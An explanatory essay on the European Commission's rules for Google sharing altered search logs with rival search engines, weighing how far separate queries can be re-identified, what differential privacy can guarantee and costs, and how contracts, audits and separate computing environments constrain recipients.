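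Requiring groups for the whole record, including the query text, would protect her, but much of the data would be lost, because 80% to 90% of the distinct queries Google receives over 13 months each come from a single user. Alphabet's compromise of May 2026, which would have replaced rare queries with similar common ones, also required at least five signed-in users for each combination of query, place, device and language. The Commission calculated that, with daily releases, fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep all their details, and 80% to 90% would lose the country, device type and language. A further rule for web addresses would remove 50% to 60% of those in the results, which rivals need in order to decide which pages to visit. The Commission was defending its own method against Alphabet's, but its figures are to be expected given how few queries are repeated.

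Queries can be rare for two reasons. The question about cereal is rare because people can word it in many ways, and it reveals almost nothing about who asked it. The teacher's query is rare because few people are in her situation. A threshold for whole queries removes both queries, while one for individual words keeps them. A language model could probably tell the two kinds of rare query apart in many cases, but the Commission's method relies on publicly available software that looks for names, addresses and numbers.

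## Whether separate search queries can be traced to a person

Under the Commission's rules, Google could share the query "wheelchair teacher discrimination claim leuven" because each word in it is common. A recipient trying to identify who typed it would have little other information besides the clicks and a few coarse details. By contrast, the agent that found plausible names for ten AOL users had more than 200 queries from each of them.

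An attacker can try to trace separate queries to a person in two ways. One is to look for the few queries that contain enough detail to identify the person who typed them. The other is to try to work out which queries came from the same person, rebuild part of a history, and then use the methods that work on histories. Regrouping queries is much harder than spotting a revealing one, and a safeguard against one attack may do nothing against the other.

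### Queries that identify their own author

A name in a query is weak evidence of who typed it. A query reveals more if it describes a rare situation, like the teacher's, that mainly concerns the person in it.

Alphabet checked a week of searches from the European Economic Area for queries containing both a name and an exact address, and found around 2,400, according to PPC Land. The Commission concluded that such queries are extremely rare, and noted that some of the addresses might be doctors' offices rather than homes.

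At the same rate, the 13 months of data that a recipient may keep would contain about 135,000 of them. But Alphabet counted them before applying the 50-user minimum for names and addresses, which would remove almost every private address that the software recognizes. Descriptions like the teacher's contain no address, so Alphabet did not count them.

A recipient could also compare Google's data with its own log. Suppose the teacher is logged in to a rival search engine, gets poor results there and types the same words into Google. Most distinct queries come from only one user, so if the rival finds her exact words in Google's data for the same day and region, she probably typed them both times. The contract forbids this attack, but it needs neither regrouping nor a language model. The rival already had the query, so it would learn fairly little beyond what she clicked on Google and how she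 refined her search.

Damien (Ted) Desfontaines argues that the method is designed so that even someone who re-identifies a record learns nothing useful about the person. That is nearly true of the rival in this example, but not when the same query contains both the clue to who someone is and the secret, as the teacher's does with her wheelchair and her legal claim.

### Putting one person's queries back together

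Suppose an attacker has traced one query to the teacher and wants to know what else she searched for that day. She shares her region, language and device type with 25,000 people, who each make three searches a day. The group's data for that day contain 75,000 queries, and only two besides the traced one are hers.

An attacker who has one of a woman's three queries could use a program to compare it with each of the 75,000 others and decide whether the same person typed both. If the program wrongly links two people's queries only once in 1,000 comparisons, it would still make about 75 false links. Even if it also found both of her other queries, only two of its 77 links would be right, a precision of 2.6%. For half of its links to be right, it could make only one false link in about 37,500 comparisons.

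The size of the group makes a large difference, as the next table shows for the same program.

| People in the group | Queries that day | False links | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 40% |
| 25,000 | 75,000 | 75 | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 | 0.7% |

Most users are in groups of at least 25,000. The few in smaller groups have less protection. They probably search on a tablet or in a language that is uncommon in their region.

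A rare interest also makes linking easier, because the attacker can ignore everyone who doesn't share it. Suppose a woman's traced query is about beekeeping, and the group made six other searches about bees that day, two of them hers. If the attacker links all six to her, a third of those links are correct. If her two queries also mention a wheelchair, the attacker can probably pick out just those two.

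This would reveal only her searches about bees. If she also looked up a lawyer, that query is still somewhere among the 75,000. An attacker might reach it through shared details, for instance by linking a query about bees and a wheelchair to one about a wheelchair and a school, and then to one about employment law. But each added link makes an error more likely. If a chain has three links, each with a 50% chance of being right, the whole chain has a 12.5% chance.

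Thelma Arnold's searches would also have been hard to regroup, because a query about landscapers in Lilburn has little in common with one about hand tremors.

### The Commission's experiments on regrouping

The Commission had two outside anonymization experts test how well an attacker could regroup queries. PPC Land describes two experiments from the full decision. Ted helped design and test the Commission's method, so the experiments were not an independent check.

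In one experiment, a language model sorted queries from people with the same region, language and device type into possible sessions, clusters that might each come from one person, and looked for the most sensitive and identifying material. Experts then read the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible sessions. Many of the clusters were wrong. None of the correct ones directly identified anybody, and a real attacker would not have known which were correct.

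Five sessions are too few to rule out that some of the 30,000 identified their authors. If one in 1,000 did, there would be 30 such sessions, and the experts could easily have missed them all. The experts chose cases that seemed especially risky, but the most sensitive searches are not always the most identifying. A search about abortion could come from many people, while a less sensitive search, such as one for parking near a village school, reveals more about where someone goes.

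The other experiment measured how often an attacker would group queries correctly, depending on how similar the queries were and how many others surrounded them. Queries about a similar topic scored between 0.3 and 0.7 on the similarity scale.

| Queries to be linked | Queries in the group | Chance of a correct cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 5,000 | About 50% |
| Very similar | 50,000 | 20% |
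| On a similar topic | 1,000 | As low as 10% |
| Dissimilar | Not given | Close to a random guess |

The experts' report originally gave 20% for very similar queries in a group of 5,000. Alphabet noticed the mistake. The figure for that size was about 50%, and the experts had meant a group of 50,000. The Commission called it a clerical error that did not affect the findings.

The correction matters most for people in small groups. If each person searches three times a day, the smallest permitted group would make about 3,000 queries a day, and an attacker might link very similar ones correctly more than half the time. The group of 25,000 in the example above would make 75,000 a day, and the attacker would probably be right less than 20% of the time.

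Linking the queries that are easiest to link reveals the least. For example, an attacker who connects "wheelchair ramp leuven" with "wheelchair ramps leuven price" learns almost nothing new. The Commission points out that the danger comes from connecting unrelated searches into a profile, but the attacker did hardly better than chance at linking such searches.

If a person has two other queries in a group of 1,000, a random guess finds one of them 0.2% of the time, so even an attacker who is right only 10% of the time does 50 times better than chance. That accuracy is useless to a blackmailer who needs to be sure, but it might be good enough for a company that wants to improve advertising profiles, which are often wrong anyway.

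Alphabet criticized the experts for focusing on English queries and on searches from the same day. The second objection seems more serious, because recipients get a new file every day and can keep each one for 13 months. For ordinary searches, more days don't make an attacker more accurate, because each day adds three of the teacher's queries but also about 75 false links.

Separate queries can be linked to one person when they concern a rare interest. Suppose the teacher is the only person in her region who looks up beekeeping for wheelchair users, and she does so once a month. After 13 months a recipient would have 13 such queries, and a language model could recognize them as probably hers however large the daily groups were. One might mention a town, another a school roof and a third the date of an open day. The results on linked histories would then apply to her at least in part, although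 she would have been protected on any one day. An experiment limited to a single day would miss this.

### What counts as too much risk

The Commission's three tests are whether an attacker can, with high certainty, find a chosen person's searches, name the person who made a randomly chosen search, or identify a large number of people by reasonably simple methods. The attacker could be the recipient, a malicious employee or an outsider who was never supposed to have the data.

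Almost any log of separate queries would pass the test for random searches, because most queries are as ordinary as "weather leuven".

Whether a log passes the test for chosen people depends on who the attacker chooses and what the attacker already knows. The searches of an office worker who looks up recipes and football scores may be impossible to find. A former pupil who works for a recipient may find the teacher's searches fairly easily if they contain the word "wheelchair". The Commission's wording does not make clear whether a log fails the test if the attack works on one such person, or only if it works on most people.

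Only the test for large numbers takes the size of the log into account. Its result is also the most likely to change in a few years, because a method that requires a team of engineers today may soon require only one person with a capable model, and would then count as reasonably simple.

### Google's two-hour claim

In late April 2026 Alphabet told a Politico newsletter that its security team took less than two hours to link individual queries to named users under the Commission's draft rules. It said some queries contained sensitive details such as pregnancy. The claim spread quickly, and several people who objected to the plan in the public consultation appear to have written shortly afterwards.

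According to the Commission's account, reported by PPC Land, Alphabet applied the draft rules to one week of searches from Ireland. It used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and enough computing power to require managers' approval. The test lasted at least two months, although Alphabet says it had identified several people within two hours.

According to Wolters Kluwer, the team used AI tools, among other things, to imitate realistic attackers, particularly ones who link queries to outside information. When that commentary appeared, shortly before the final decision, Google had not published its findings or method, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the AI contributed or whether a person with a search engine would have found the same names.

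It is also unclear how many of the names were right. Ted says that Google largely did not validate its claims or state how certain it was. Only Google could easily have checked the names, since it can look up which account made each search. If it had reported that, say, 45 of 50 names were correct, the result would have been much harder to dismiss.

Ted also objects that Google tested the draft rather than the final rules, and that it used more resources than any recipient realistically would. The Commission adds that Google's engineers already knew the dataset and faced none of the security controls, logging or monitoring that recipients must have. It cites a 2023 blog post in which Google distinguished a full simulated attack from a test of a single component. In the Commission's view, Google had only tested a single component.

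The missing security controls are a weak objection here because the three tests apply only to the alterations. A tester has to leave out the contracts and audits.

The objection about resources is stronger, but it depends on the recipient. iTnews' *Top Google scientist says EU data measures pose privacy risk for users* names OpenAI as one of the rivals that could get the data. A company like that has capable engineers and its own models, and could easily afford the computing. Talus similarly wrote to the Commission in May that including AI chatbots was likely to affect which means of re-identification are reasonably likely. A small search engine would find it harder to spare 15 engineers for two months, and few companies of any size would assign them to work that breaks a contract.

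Google tested the draft rules. The final rules use larger groups, which make it harder to regroup people's queries or to narrow them down by place. But the minimum for words did not change, so if Google's team identified people mainly from what they had typed, many of the same queries might still get through.

The Commission says that none of Google's examples failed any of its three tests. Ted, however, says that some experiments suggested too much risk, so the Commission enlarged the regions and groups. Both accounts can be true if Google's experiments pointed to a problem without proving it. Either way, Google's testing led to better protection, though Google's main claim remains unproven.

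### Two studies of the altered data

In November 2026, two groups of researchers published tests of searches altered under the Commission's measures. They reached different conclusions, partly because they tested for different things.

D'Entremont and colleagues ran a motivated intruder test, in which researchers act as a determined attacker and try to identify real people. They decided in advance that a re-identification rate below 0.47%, or about one in 210, would count as insignificant. They found a rate of 0.094%, a little under one in 1,000, though it varied by country and region.

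By the researchers' own standard, the risk was insignificant, but that result depends on their assumptions. When they tried other ways of setting the threshold and counting uncertain matches, the risk was too high in some scenarios. The measured rate was originally a fifth of the threshold, so these changes must have increased the ratio of the rate to the threshold more than fivefold. Because the result is so sensitive to these choices, the analysis needs to be repeated on more data.

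The researchers also limited their conclusion to identity disclosure, which means working out who a record belongs to. It doesn't cover attacks that reveal something about a person without singling out a record, such as the neighbor's inference about debt advice.

The significance of a 0.094% rate depends on which of the Commission's three tests is applied. An attacker who picked one person at random would almost certainly fail to identify them. But among a million people, the same rate would mean about 940 identified. D'Entremont and colleagues spent three hours and €105 on each confirmed match, so finding 940 people would take around 2,800 hours and cost about €99,000, not counting fees for Google's Gemini model. A large company could easily afford that. Whether this amounts to identifying "a large number" of people by "reasonably simple methods" is a matter of judgment.

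The calculation assumes that the rate and the cost would stay the same at that scale. The cost per person could fall if a model did more of the work, or rise because an attacker would presumably start with the most revealing queries and then move on to harder ones.

Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, are much more critical. They also used real search data that Alphabet provided and protected under the Commission's measures. They conclude that the Commission underestimates the risk in free text and relies on rules of thumb instead of formal guarantees. In their view, the method makes the data less useful without meaningfully protecting people.

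Sánchez, with Lison and Stalla-Bourdillon, had already criticized the April draft on much the same grounds. The new paper adds observations from real data to that argument. Its main aim is to show flaws in the method, whereas d'Entremont and colleagues tried to measure how often an attack succeeds, so both can be right.

A third evaluation came from the company Woodway Assurance (2026), which announced on November 18 that the Commission needed to update its measures to ensure that Google's search data carry a low privacy risk, but also said that the data "could be considered anonymized". Khaled El Emam, a well-known researcher on re-identification, founded and leads the company. It sells software that checks whether datasets meet privacy standards, so it benefits when regulators and companies want more such checks. Its mixed verdict resembles that of d'Entremont and colleagues, published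 the same month. The two may describe the same work, so counting them as independent confirmation of each other would be a mistake.

### Who can test the data next

Independent evaluations could still lead the European Commission to amend the rules. Ideally, an evaluator would test the final rules on several months of data in several languages, use a current model with web access, and report precision and recall separately for typical people and those with rare traits. This would cover the main gap in the Commission's own experiments, which did not test whether someone could follow a rare interest from one day to the next.

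Few people can test this. Google says that from November 16, 2026, eligible search companies can request a free sample of 1,000 rows, or pay for artificial data or a 5% sample of the real dataset. Independent researchers don't qualify because they don't run search engines. Eligible companies must promise not to identify anyone, which rules out the most useful kind of test.

Even the Commission's experts, who asked for data on February 11, could not use it properly until April 8, eight days before the Commission sent Google its draft. Alphabet replied that it had never intended the system it provided to be used for privacy testing, and that its own outside experts had used the system without difficulty.

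Even with the data, a researcher needs Google to confirm who typed each query, as it did for d'Entremont and colleagues. Without that confirmation, the researcher can report how many plausible names an attack produces but not how many are right.

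## What differential privacy can protect and what it costs

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed in 2006, limits how much any one person's data can change what a data holder publishes. The holder adds random noise to the results and proves that the limit holds. The proof doesn't depend on testing attacks against real data. Those tests show how well an attack works today, and they have to be repeated whenever a better model comes out.

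### The definition

Imagine two search logs that are identical except that one includes the searches of the woman in Leuven. The holder runs the same procedure, *A*, on each log. Because *A* involves random noise, it can produce many different results, some more likely than others. *A* is differentially private if, for any two logs *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results:

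Pr[*A*(*D*₁) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*₂) is in *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where *e* is about 2.718, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If ε and δ were both zero, the probability of each result would be the same whatever people had searched for, so nobody could learn anything about the searches from it. δ (delta) covers rare failures in which the procedure reveals more than ε permits.

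Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the woman's searches are in the log. The table shows how sure the published result could make the attacker if δ is zero.

| ε | Largest change in a probability | Attacker was 50% sure, can become | Attacker was 1% sure, can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% sure | 1.1% sure |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% sure | 2.7% sure |
| 2.3 | 10 times | 91% sure | 9% sure |
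| 5 | 148 times | 99% sure | 60% sure |
| 17 | 24 million times | Almost certain | Almost certain |

These are upper limits, and a typical result reveals less. But at an ε of 17, the limit is too high to guarantee anything useful.

### Why a better model makes no difference

The definition makes no assumptions about the attacker. Suppose someone gives the published results to a language model with web access and asks it who was in the log. The possible results that would lead the model to name the woman in Leuven form one of the sets *S* in the definition, so the limit applies to them. If ε and δ are small, the model can't name her much more often than it would if she had never used the search engine. The same argument applies to any program written later.

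The limit set by differential privacy holds whatever outside information an attacker has, because it applies to every pair of logs that differ in one person's data, even when the attacker already knows what everyone else searched for. Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues chose differential privacy for search logs for this reason in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (2009).

The limit still applies when a data holder publishes more than once, though it becomes weaker. Two files that are each k-anonymous can expose someone when an attacker combines them, whereas two differentially private releases with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2. The total risk is therefore predictable, but it rises quickly. A search engine that published new results every day at an ε of 1 would reach 365 in a year by simple addition. Some increase in risk is unavoidable. The Future of Privacy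 Forum cites a mathematical result that publishing too much about a confidential dataset, too accurately, eventually exposes the data itself.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. Suppose a differentially private study of chats finds that most people who ask about a dispute with their employer later ask for a lawyer. Someone who knows that a colleague is in a dispute with her school might conclude that she is looking for a lawyer. She may not want them to know, but they could have drawn the same conclusion from the study even if she had never used the chatbot.

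The holder also chooses ε, and Korolova and colleagues note that there are no firm rules for doing so. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that an attack on chat summaries gave right answers 15% to 51% of the time at an ε of 25 and 58% to 100% at 50, compared with 100% for a similar system without differential privacy. Companies rarely use values that high, but a holder that did could still describe its data as differentially private.

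A differential privacy guarantee may cover only one query or conversation. If ε is 0.01 for each query, someone with 1,000 queries in the log has a total ε of up to 10. To protect all of a person's entries together, the data holder must know which entries belong to the same person, and someone with two accounts will look like two people.

### Publishing queries with noisy counts

Korolova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed a way to publish common queries that protects each person rather than each query. It has four steps:

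1. **Limit each person's contribution.** The holder keeps only the first *d* queries each person typed, and a fixed number of their clicks.
2. **Choose the queries.** The holder counts how often each query occurs and adds random noise to the count. It publishes the query only if the total is above a threshold, *K*.
3. **Publish the counts.** The holder adds fresh noise to the count of each chosen query and publishes the sum.
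4. **Publish the clicks.** For each of the query's top ten results, the holder publishes the number of clicks, also with noise. The results themselves are not secret, since anyone can type the query and see them. This assumes that the search engine shows everybody the same results.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes large values exponentially rarer than small ones. Its scale is the average absolute value of the noise. One person can change the counts by at most *d* in total, so a scale of *d*/ε is enough to hide that change.

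A threshold without noise would not be differentially private. Under Google's 2024 rule, a query needed 30 users to be published. If an attacker knew 29 people who had typed a query and knew that only the teacher could be the thirtieth, its publication would prove she had typed it. With noise, the query might have been published even if she had not typed it.

The method needs a δ above zero because it publishes only queries that somebody typed. If the teacher is the only person who typed a query, its chance of appearing without her data is zero, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero. So δ has to cover the small chance that noise lifts her query's count over the threshold.

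Suppose the holder keeps ten queries per person and uses an ε of 1 to choose which queries to publish, so the noise has a scale of 10. In the simplest case, the teacher typed a unique query once. The chance that noise lifts its count from 1 to above *K* is:

½ × e^(−(*K* − 1)/10)

To keep this at one in a million, the holder needs a threshold of 1 + 10 × ln(500,000), or about 132. The next table shows how that threshold affects other queries.

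| Times the query occurs | Chance that the holder publishes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 40 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 | 2% |
| 132 | About 50% |
| 165 | 98% |
| 200 | 99.9% |

The full method needs a higher threshold because a person might type the same unique query ten times, or ten different ones. Korolova and colleagues set the threshold at *K* = *d*(1 − ln(2δ/*d*)/ε), which is about 164 for the same values. Publishing the counts and clicks adds to the total ε.

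A chance of one in a million may also be too high for a large log. If each of the EU's 450 million inhabitants typed one unique secret, noise would reveal about 450 of them on average. Korolova and colleagues therefore advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of users. In the simplified case, lowering the chance to one in a billion raises the threshold only from 132 to about 201.

### Why this doesn't work for rare queries

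Korolova and colleagues tested the method on a week of October 2007 logs from a large search engine, with an ε of about 2.3 for choosing the queries and a δ of one in 100,000. They could publish at most 0.75% of the distinct queries. These were the most common queries, so they made up 10% to 35% of all searches, depending on how many queries per person the method kept.

With 21 queries per person, strengthening privacy by reducing ε from 2.3 to 0.7 lowered the share of searches retained only from 33% to 28%, because the most common queries were far above either threshold. The share of distinct queries retained fell from 0.10% to 0.03%.

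Differentially private search data can be enough for research on what large numbers of people search for. Korolova and colleagues listed the nine fears that people searched for most in a year of logs. The published data gave the same nine fears in a slightly different order, with flying and heights at the top. The published queries also included "how to tie a windsor knot".

Differentially private search data is far less useful to a rival search engine, which mainly needs help with rare queries. At a threshold of 132, the 15% of Google's daily queries that are new would have almost no chance of appearing until many people had typed them. The method also leaves out most query refinements. It can publish a click on a suggested query, but not the step from "grand prix" to "grand prix attack" when the user typed both queries.

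A bigger log helps somewhat. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of users, so Google could publish many more queries than a smaller company. When the method kept 20 queries per person, a year of logs produced 184 times as many distinct queries as a single day. But the published share of all distinct queries stayed about the same, because a longer log also contains more rare queries. Waiting for a year of logs also delays the release, while publishing every day uses up the privacy budget, ε.

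Adding noise to the European Commission's word test would not make the released queries differentially private. The list of approved words could be differentially private, but Google would still publish whole queries made from those words. The query "wheelchair teacher discrimination claim leuven" would almost certainly appear if the teacher had typed it and almost certainly not appear otherwise. Differential privacy with small ε and δ doesn't allow such a large difference in probability. A holder that publishes unaltered queries that only one person typed can't give that person a meaningful differential privacy guarantee.

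Ted considers guarantees that hold against any attacker "largely incompatible" with making the data reasonably useful to rivals. Ted was defending the Commission's chosen alternative, but also co-wrote a differentially private method, now used by Google's researchers, for publishing keywords. The Future of Privacy Forum, which opposes neither approach on principle, calls differential privacy the strongest option in theory but rates its suitability for search logs as "low". The 2007 results and the definition of differential privacy support this view for rare queries.

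### Private summaries of chatbot use

Anthropic's Clio system reports what people use the company's chatbot for. In it, language models summarize conversations, group similar ones and describe each group. Clio drops small groups and instructs the models to leave out personal details, but nobody can prove how well these steps protect privacy.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built by Google researchers, that summarizes groups of similar conversations and is proven to be differentially private. A model summarizes each conversation, and the system turns the summary into an embedding. A differentially private program then groups similar conversations, and the system discards any group whose noisy size is too small. The system samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list. The system adds noise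 to the keyword counts and gives only the top keywords to another model, which writes the group's description and can't repeat a conversation because it doesn't receive the conversations.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio that had no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The total ε in the table is the sum of the values for each step.

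| Total ε | Share of the comparison system's topics that Urania found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the grouping step. With more noise, this step places many groups where there are few or no conversations. Even an ε of 5 could, in the worst case, raise an attacker's certainty from 1% to 60%, so Urania lost most of the topics before reaching a setting that offers strong protection.

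A language model rated the private summaries better than the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because the private summaries were shorter and more focused. But when the model scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the comparisons are only weak evidence that the noise did not reduce their quality.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a successor that Google researchers published in October 2026, avoids the grouping step. A model writes a summary and a few keywords for each document. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and shows a model only the keywords that pass a threshold. The model proposes topics, the system assigns each document to one, and the process repeats within each topic. When ε is very small, fewer keywords pass, so the topics become broader. If none pass, the model makes up plausible topics from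 its general knowledge, which protects everyone but reveals nothing new about the data.

Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope and Urania at ε values of 0.1, 1 and 10. Calliope's descriptions made it easier to tell which group a text belonged to, even though Urania had used twice the stated ε. The two systems' groups were about equally consistent. Calliope cost about $175 for a million short texts, compared with $40 for Urania. The tests used public collections such as bank customers' questions, film reviews and news articles, so they don't show how many topics Calliope would lose on long, messy chats.

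Google has also used Urania on its own users' chats. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Gemini to create or edit images. It reports a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ at zero. The study produced about 800 groups, with titles such as "Transforming Photos into Artistic Oil Paintings", and estimated how often people in each group asked for things like different lighting.

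This study found many groups at an ε of 0.04, even though Urania had found few topics at an ε of 5, probably in part because Google analyzed only a random sample of conversations. If each conversation had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, an analysis with an ε of 1.6 would give each conversation in the full collection an ε of about 0.04. This works only if nobody outside Google finds out which conversations it selected. A large sample also helps because the same amount of noise matters less when the counts are high.

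Tucker-Ray and colleagues did not compare their groups with results from an unprotected system, so the loss of quality is unknown. They say that noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests in different categories. The guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone with 25 conversations in the collection has an ε of up to 1, and someone with 100 has an ε of up to 4. Liu and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both leave person-level protection to future work.

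### Artificial queries and trained models

A holder could instead train a language model on the log with differential privacy. Training repeatedly adjusts the model so that it predicts the text better. Differentially private training limits how much each person's text can affect an adjustment, then adds noise. The privacy guarantee covers the finished model and any artificial text it generates, since generating text doesn't use the log again. The holder can share the artificial text or the model.

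The Future of Privacy Forum rates artificial data as "medium" for search logs, one level above differential privacy used directly. It warns that artificial data may miss important details of the original.

Such a model might write rare queries that nobody typed. If it has learned how people search for wheelchairs, teachers and legal claims, it could produce a query like the teacher's without her data. The generated query would reveal little about her, but a rival could still use it to practice answering unusual questions.

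Other information is harder to replace. Rivals want to know which obscure page answered a few people's odd question. If only two or three people clicked on that page, a strong privacy guarantee hides their clicks, and the model can't reliably pass them on. It also can't reliably learn a word that only a few people started using this week.

### Whether the guarantee covers attacks by language models

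Lermen and colleagues say that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases and do not account for attacks like theirs.

K-anonymity protects people only against attackers who use the details the data holder listed in advance. A language model can use almost any detail in a text to identify someone, including a mention of beehives on a school roof.

The criticism is wrong about a correctly applied differential privacy guarantee, which needs no such list and makes no assumption about how the attacker matches people. Lermen and colleagues attacked collections of individual profiles, and their attack would have no profiles to compare if a search company published only noisy counts by the method of Korolova and colleagues. Even if a model found some other way to use the counts, the guarantee would still hold. Lermen and colleagues did not test their attack on differentially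 private data.

Their warning is still useful in practice, though, because much of the text people want to share can't have a strong guarantee and remain readable. Forum users post so that others can read what they wrote, and a data holder can't release the teacher's letter word for word and also hide whether she wrote it. Data holders can also apply differential privacy badly, for example by choosing an ε of 17, protecting each message separately, or adding noise to the counts and then publishing the original text beside them. In all these cases the proof offers little or no protection, and people's privacy again depends on what a model can infer. Anyone who relies on such a release needs to know ε and δ, whether they cover a person or a single entry, and whether everything in the release went through the private procedure.

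## Contracts, audits and controlled access

Differential privacy can't protect people who typed rare queries if those queries are released in their original wording, which is how rivals want them. A company that has to share such queries can still restrict what recipients do with them. In a no-reidentification pledge, the recipient promises by contract not to try to identify anyone in the data. The pledge determines who may try and what a recipient risks by trying, but it leaves the data unchanged, so it doesn't make it any harder for a language model to trace a query to the person who typed it.

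A contract binds only those who sign it. The teacher isn't a party to it, so she depends on Google to enforce it, and she would probably never learn that a recipient had looked her up. A regulator or court that requires the pledge can also supervise it. A legislature could make re-identification a crime, which would cover people who never signed, though investigators would still have to find the offenders.

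Orders to share data don't always ban re-identification from the start. In the US antitrust case against Google, the Justice Department proposed privacy protections for user data that Google would have to give its competitors. Brookings' *Privacy protections in the Google search case* called them "woefully lacking" and asked for a ban on attempted re-identification, among other things. The judge let a five-person technical committee set the security measures and decide which competitors qualify, according to the news outlet LAist.

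### What recipients must agree to in the EU

The European Commission added rules about who can get Google's search data, where they keep it and what they use it for. Google checks that applicants meet the minimums for company age and number of users. It can also reject a company that is under EU sanctions, that can't guarantee EU-level protection for data it takes abroad, or that is controlled by a country posing a serious security or data protection risk. One sign of such a risk is a law that makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them.

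Wolters Kluwer's commentary objects that governments normally make such judgments, because they have intelligence and diplomatic contacts that Google lacks. Google also has a conflict of interest, since every company it rejects is a competitor. The Commission can itself exclude a company on public security grounds. According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, Google must list all recipients of the data on a public web page.

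The table gives the main terms, as described in PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries from EU rivals* and on the European Commission's page about the case.

| Subject | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|
| Storage | Keep the data in a separate computing environment where nobody can query it together with other data, and copy nothing out of it, even to a work laptop |
| Purpose | Use the data only to improve its search engine, not for advertising, consumer profiles or copying Google's results on a large scale |
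| Chatbots | Use the data only to improve how a chatbot finds web pages, not to train the general-purpose language model behind it |
| Identification | Never link records to other data, try to identify a searcher, restore details that Google removed or work out which separate queries came from the same person |
| Staff | Limit access to people who need it, train them every year and require logins that resist phishing |
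| Logs | Record which person or program used the data, and keep these records for a year |
| Models | Document every model trained on the data, and test it before release for output that could expose a searcher |
| Sharing | Pass the data to nobody, and let subcontractors work only inside the separate environment |
| Deletion | Erase the data after 13 months |

Even a failed attempt to identify someone breaks the contract, so Google would not have to prove that a recipient had found the right person.

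An independent auditor inspects each recipient before it gets the data, within six months after it starts using them, and every year after that. The report before access covers whether the recipient has credible plans to develop its own search engine and whether its safeguards are well designed. Later reports cover whether the safeguards worked, based on tests of samples from at least 12 months of operation, or from three months for the first of these reports. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. The Commission can order an extra audit if it suspects a breach.

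The April draft would have allowed 15 months between the first two audits. Alphabet objected that recipients could misuse the data in the meantime, and asked for the gap to be cut to six months. Companies can try the free sample and the artificial data without an audit. In Google's earlier version of the free sample, the 1,000 rows covered 58 distinct queries.

### Employees and product teams

Suppose one of the teacher's former pupils works for a recipient of the data and wonders whether the teacher has been looking for a lawyer. If the pupil searches the data for her, the access log records the pupil's name, and the yearly training should have made clear that such a search is a breach. The logging and training probably deter most searches made out of idle curiosity.

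But the pupil might also come across her query during ordinary work. "Wheelchair teacher discrimination claim leuven" is short enough to remember, and the company's logs would not record what the pupil looked up at home that evening.

A product team that wants to improve advertising profiles has to take a large number of records out of the separate environment or bring the company's own user data into it, because a few remembered queries are not enough. The April draft did not require such an environment. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, such an environment makes linking technically impossible.

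The environment cannot rule out deliberate linking, because the recipient runs it and some of the recipient's staff must be able to change the settings. Google complains on its page for applicants that the measures make it hand over personal data and then rely on the recipients to keep that data separate. The environment makes accidental linking unlikely. A team that wanted to link the data on purpose would probably need an administrator's help, and anyone who knew about it could report it.

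Before the Commission added this requirement, Truth on the Market concluded that contracts and audits could not handle capable companies that nobody classes as hostile but that "may still behave adversarially in practice". Ted expects the prospect of losing the data to deter such companies.

Whether that is enough depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company considers only its profits, a breach is not worth it when

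*p* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach, *L* is what the company loses if that happens and *G* is what it gains from the breach. If losing the data would cost a company €50 million and misusing them would earn it €2 million, the threat works as long as the company expects at least a 4% chance of detection. A small search engine whose business depends on the data has much more to lose, relative to its size, than a large technology company for which search is a sideline.

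The threat of losing access weakens over time, because each recipient can get the data for up to five years and a company in its final months has little access left to lose. Fines or damages would still deter it. Alphabet asked for the right to suspend access and seek damages because it thought contractual penalties would be unenforceable in Ireland and the United Kingdom. PPC Land could not report the Commission's answer because its copy of the decision ended before the rules on suspension and penalties.

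The company would lose the data, but the former pupil would risk only a job and might not think of a quick look as a risk at all.

### Thieves and governments

The contract does not bind someone who breaks into a recipient's computers. Its security rules make theft harder, but every additional recipient is another place to steal the data from. If each of ten recipients had a 1% chance of a serious break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year would be almost 10%. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk but does much less against someone who has taken over the account of an employee with access, so the contract also requires logins that resist phishing.

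If the logs are stolen, EU privacy law requires the recipient to report the theft, and the recipient may also have to warn the people affected. But it does not know who typed the queries. It could warn people named in them, such as a shopkeeper whom others had looked up, but it could not warn the teacher without identifying her, which the contract forbids.

A government could also force a recipient to hand over the data. Alphabet raised this possibility, naming the United States in particular. In response, the Commission required Google to consider foreign laws when deciding whether a company may take the data outside the European Economic Area. This helps to keep the data out of some countries, but the recipient's promise does not bind a government that has obtained the data.

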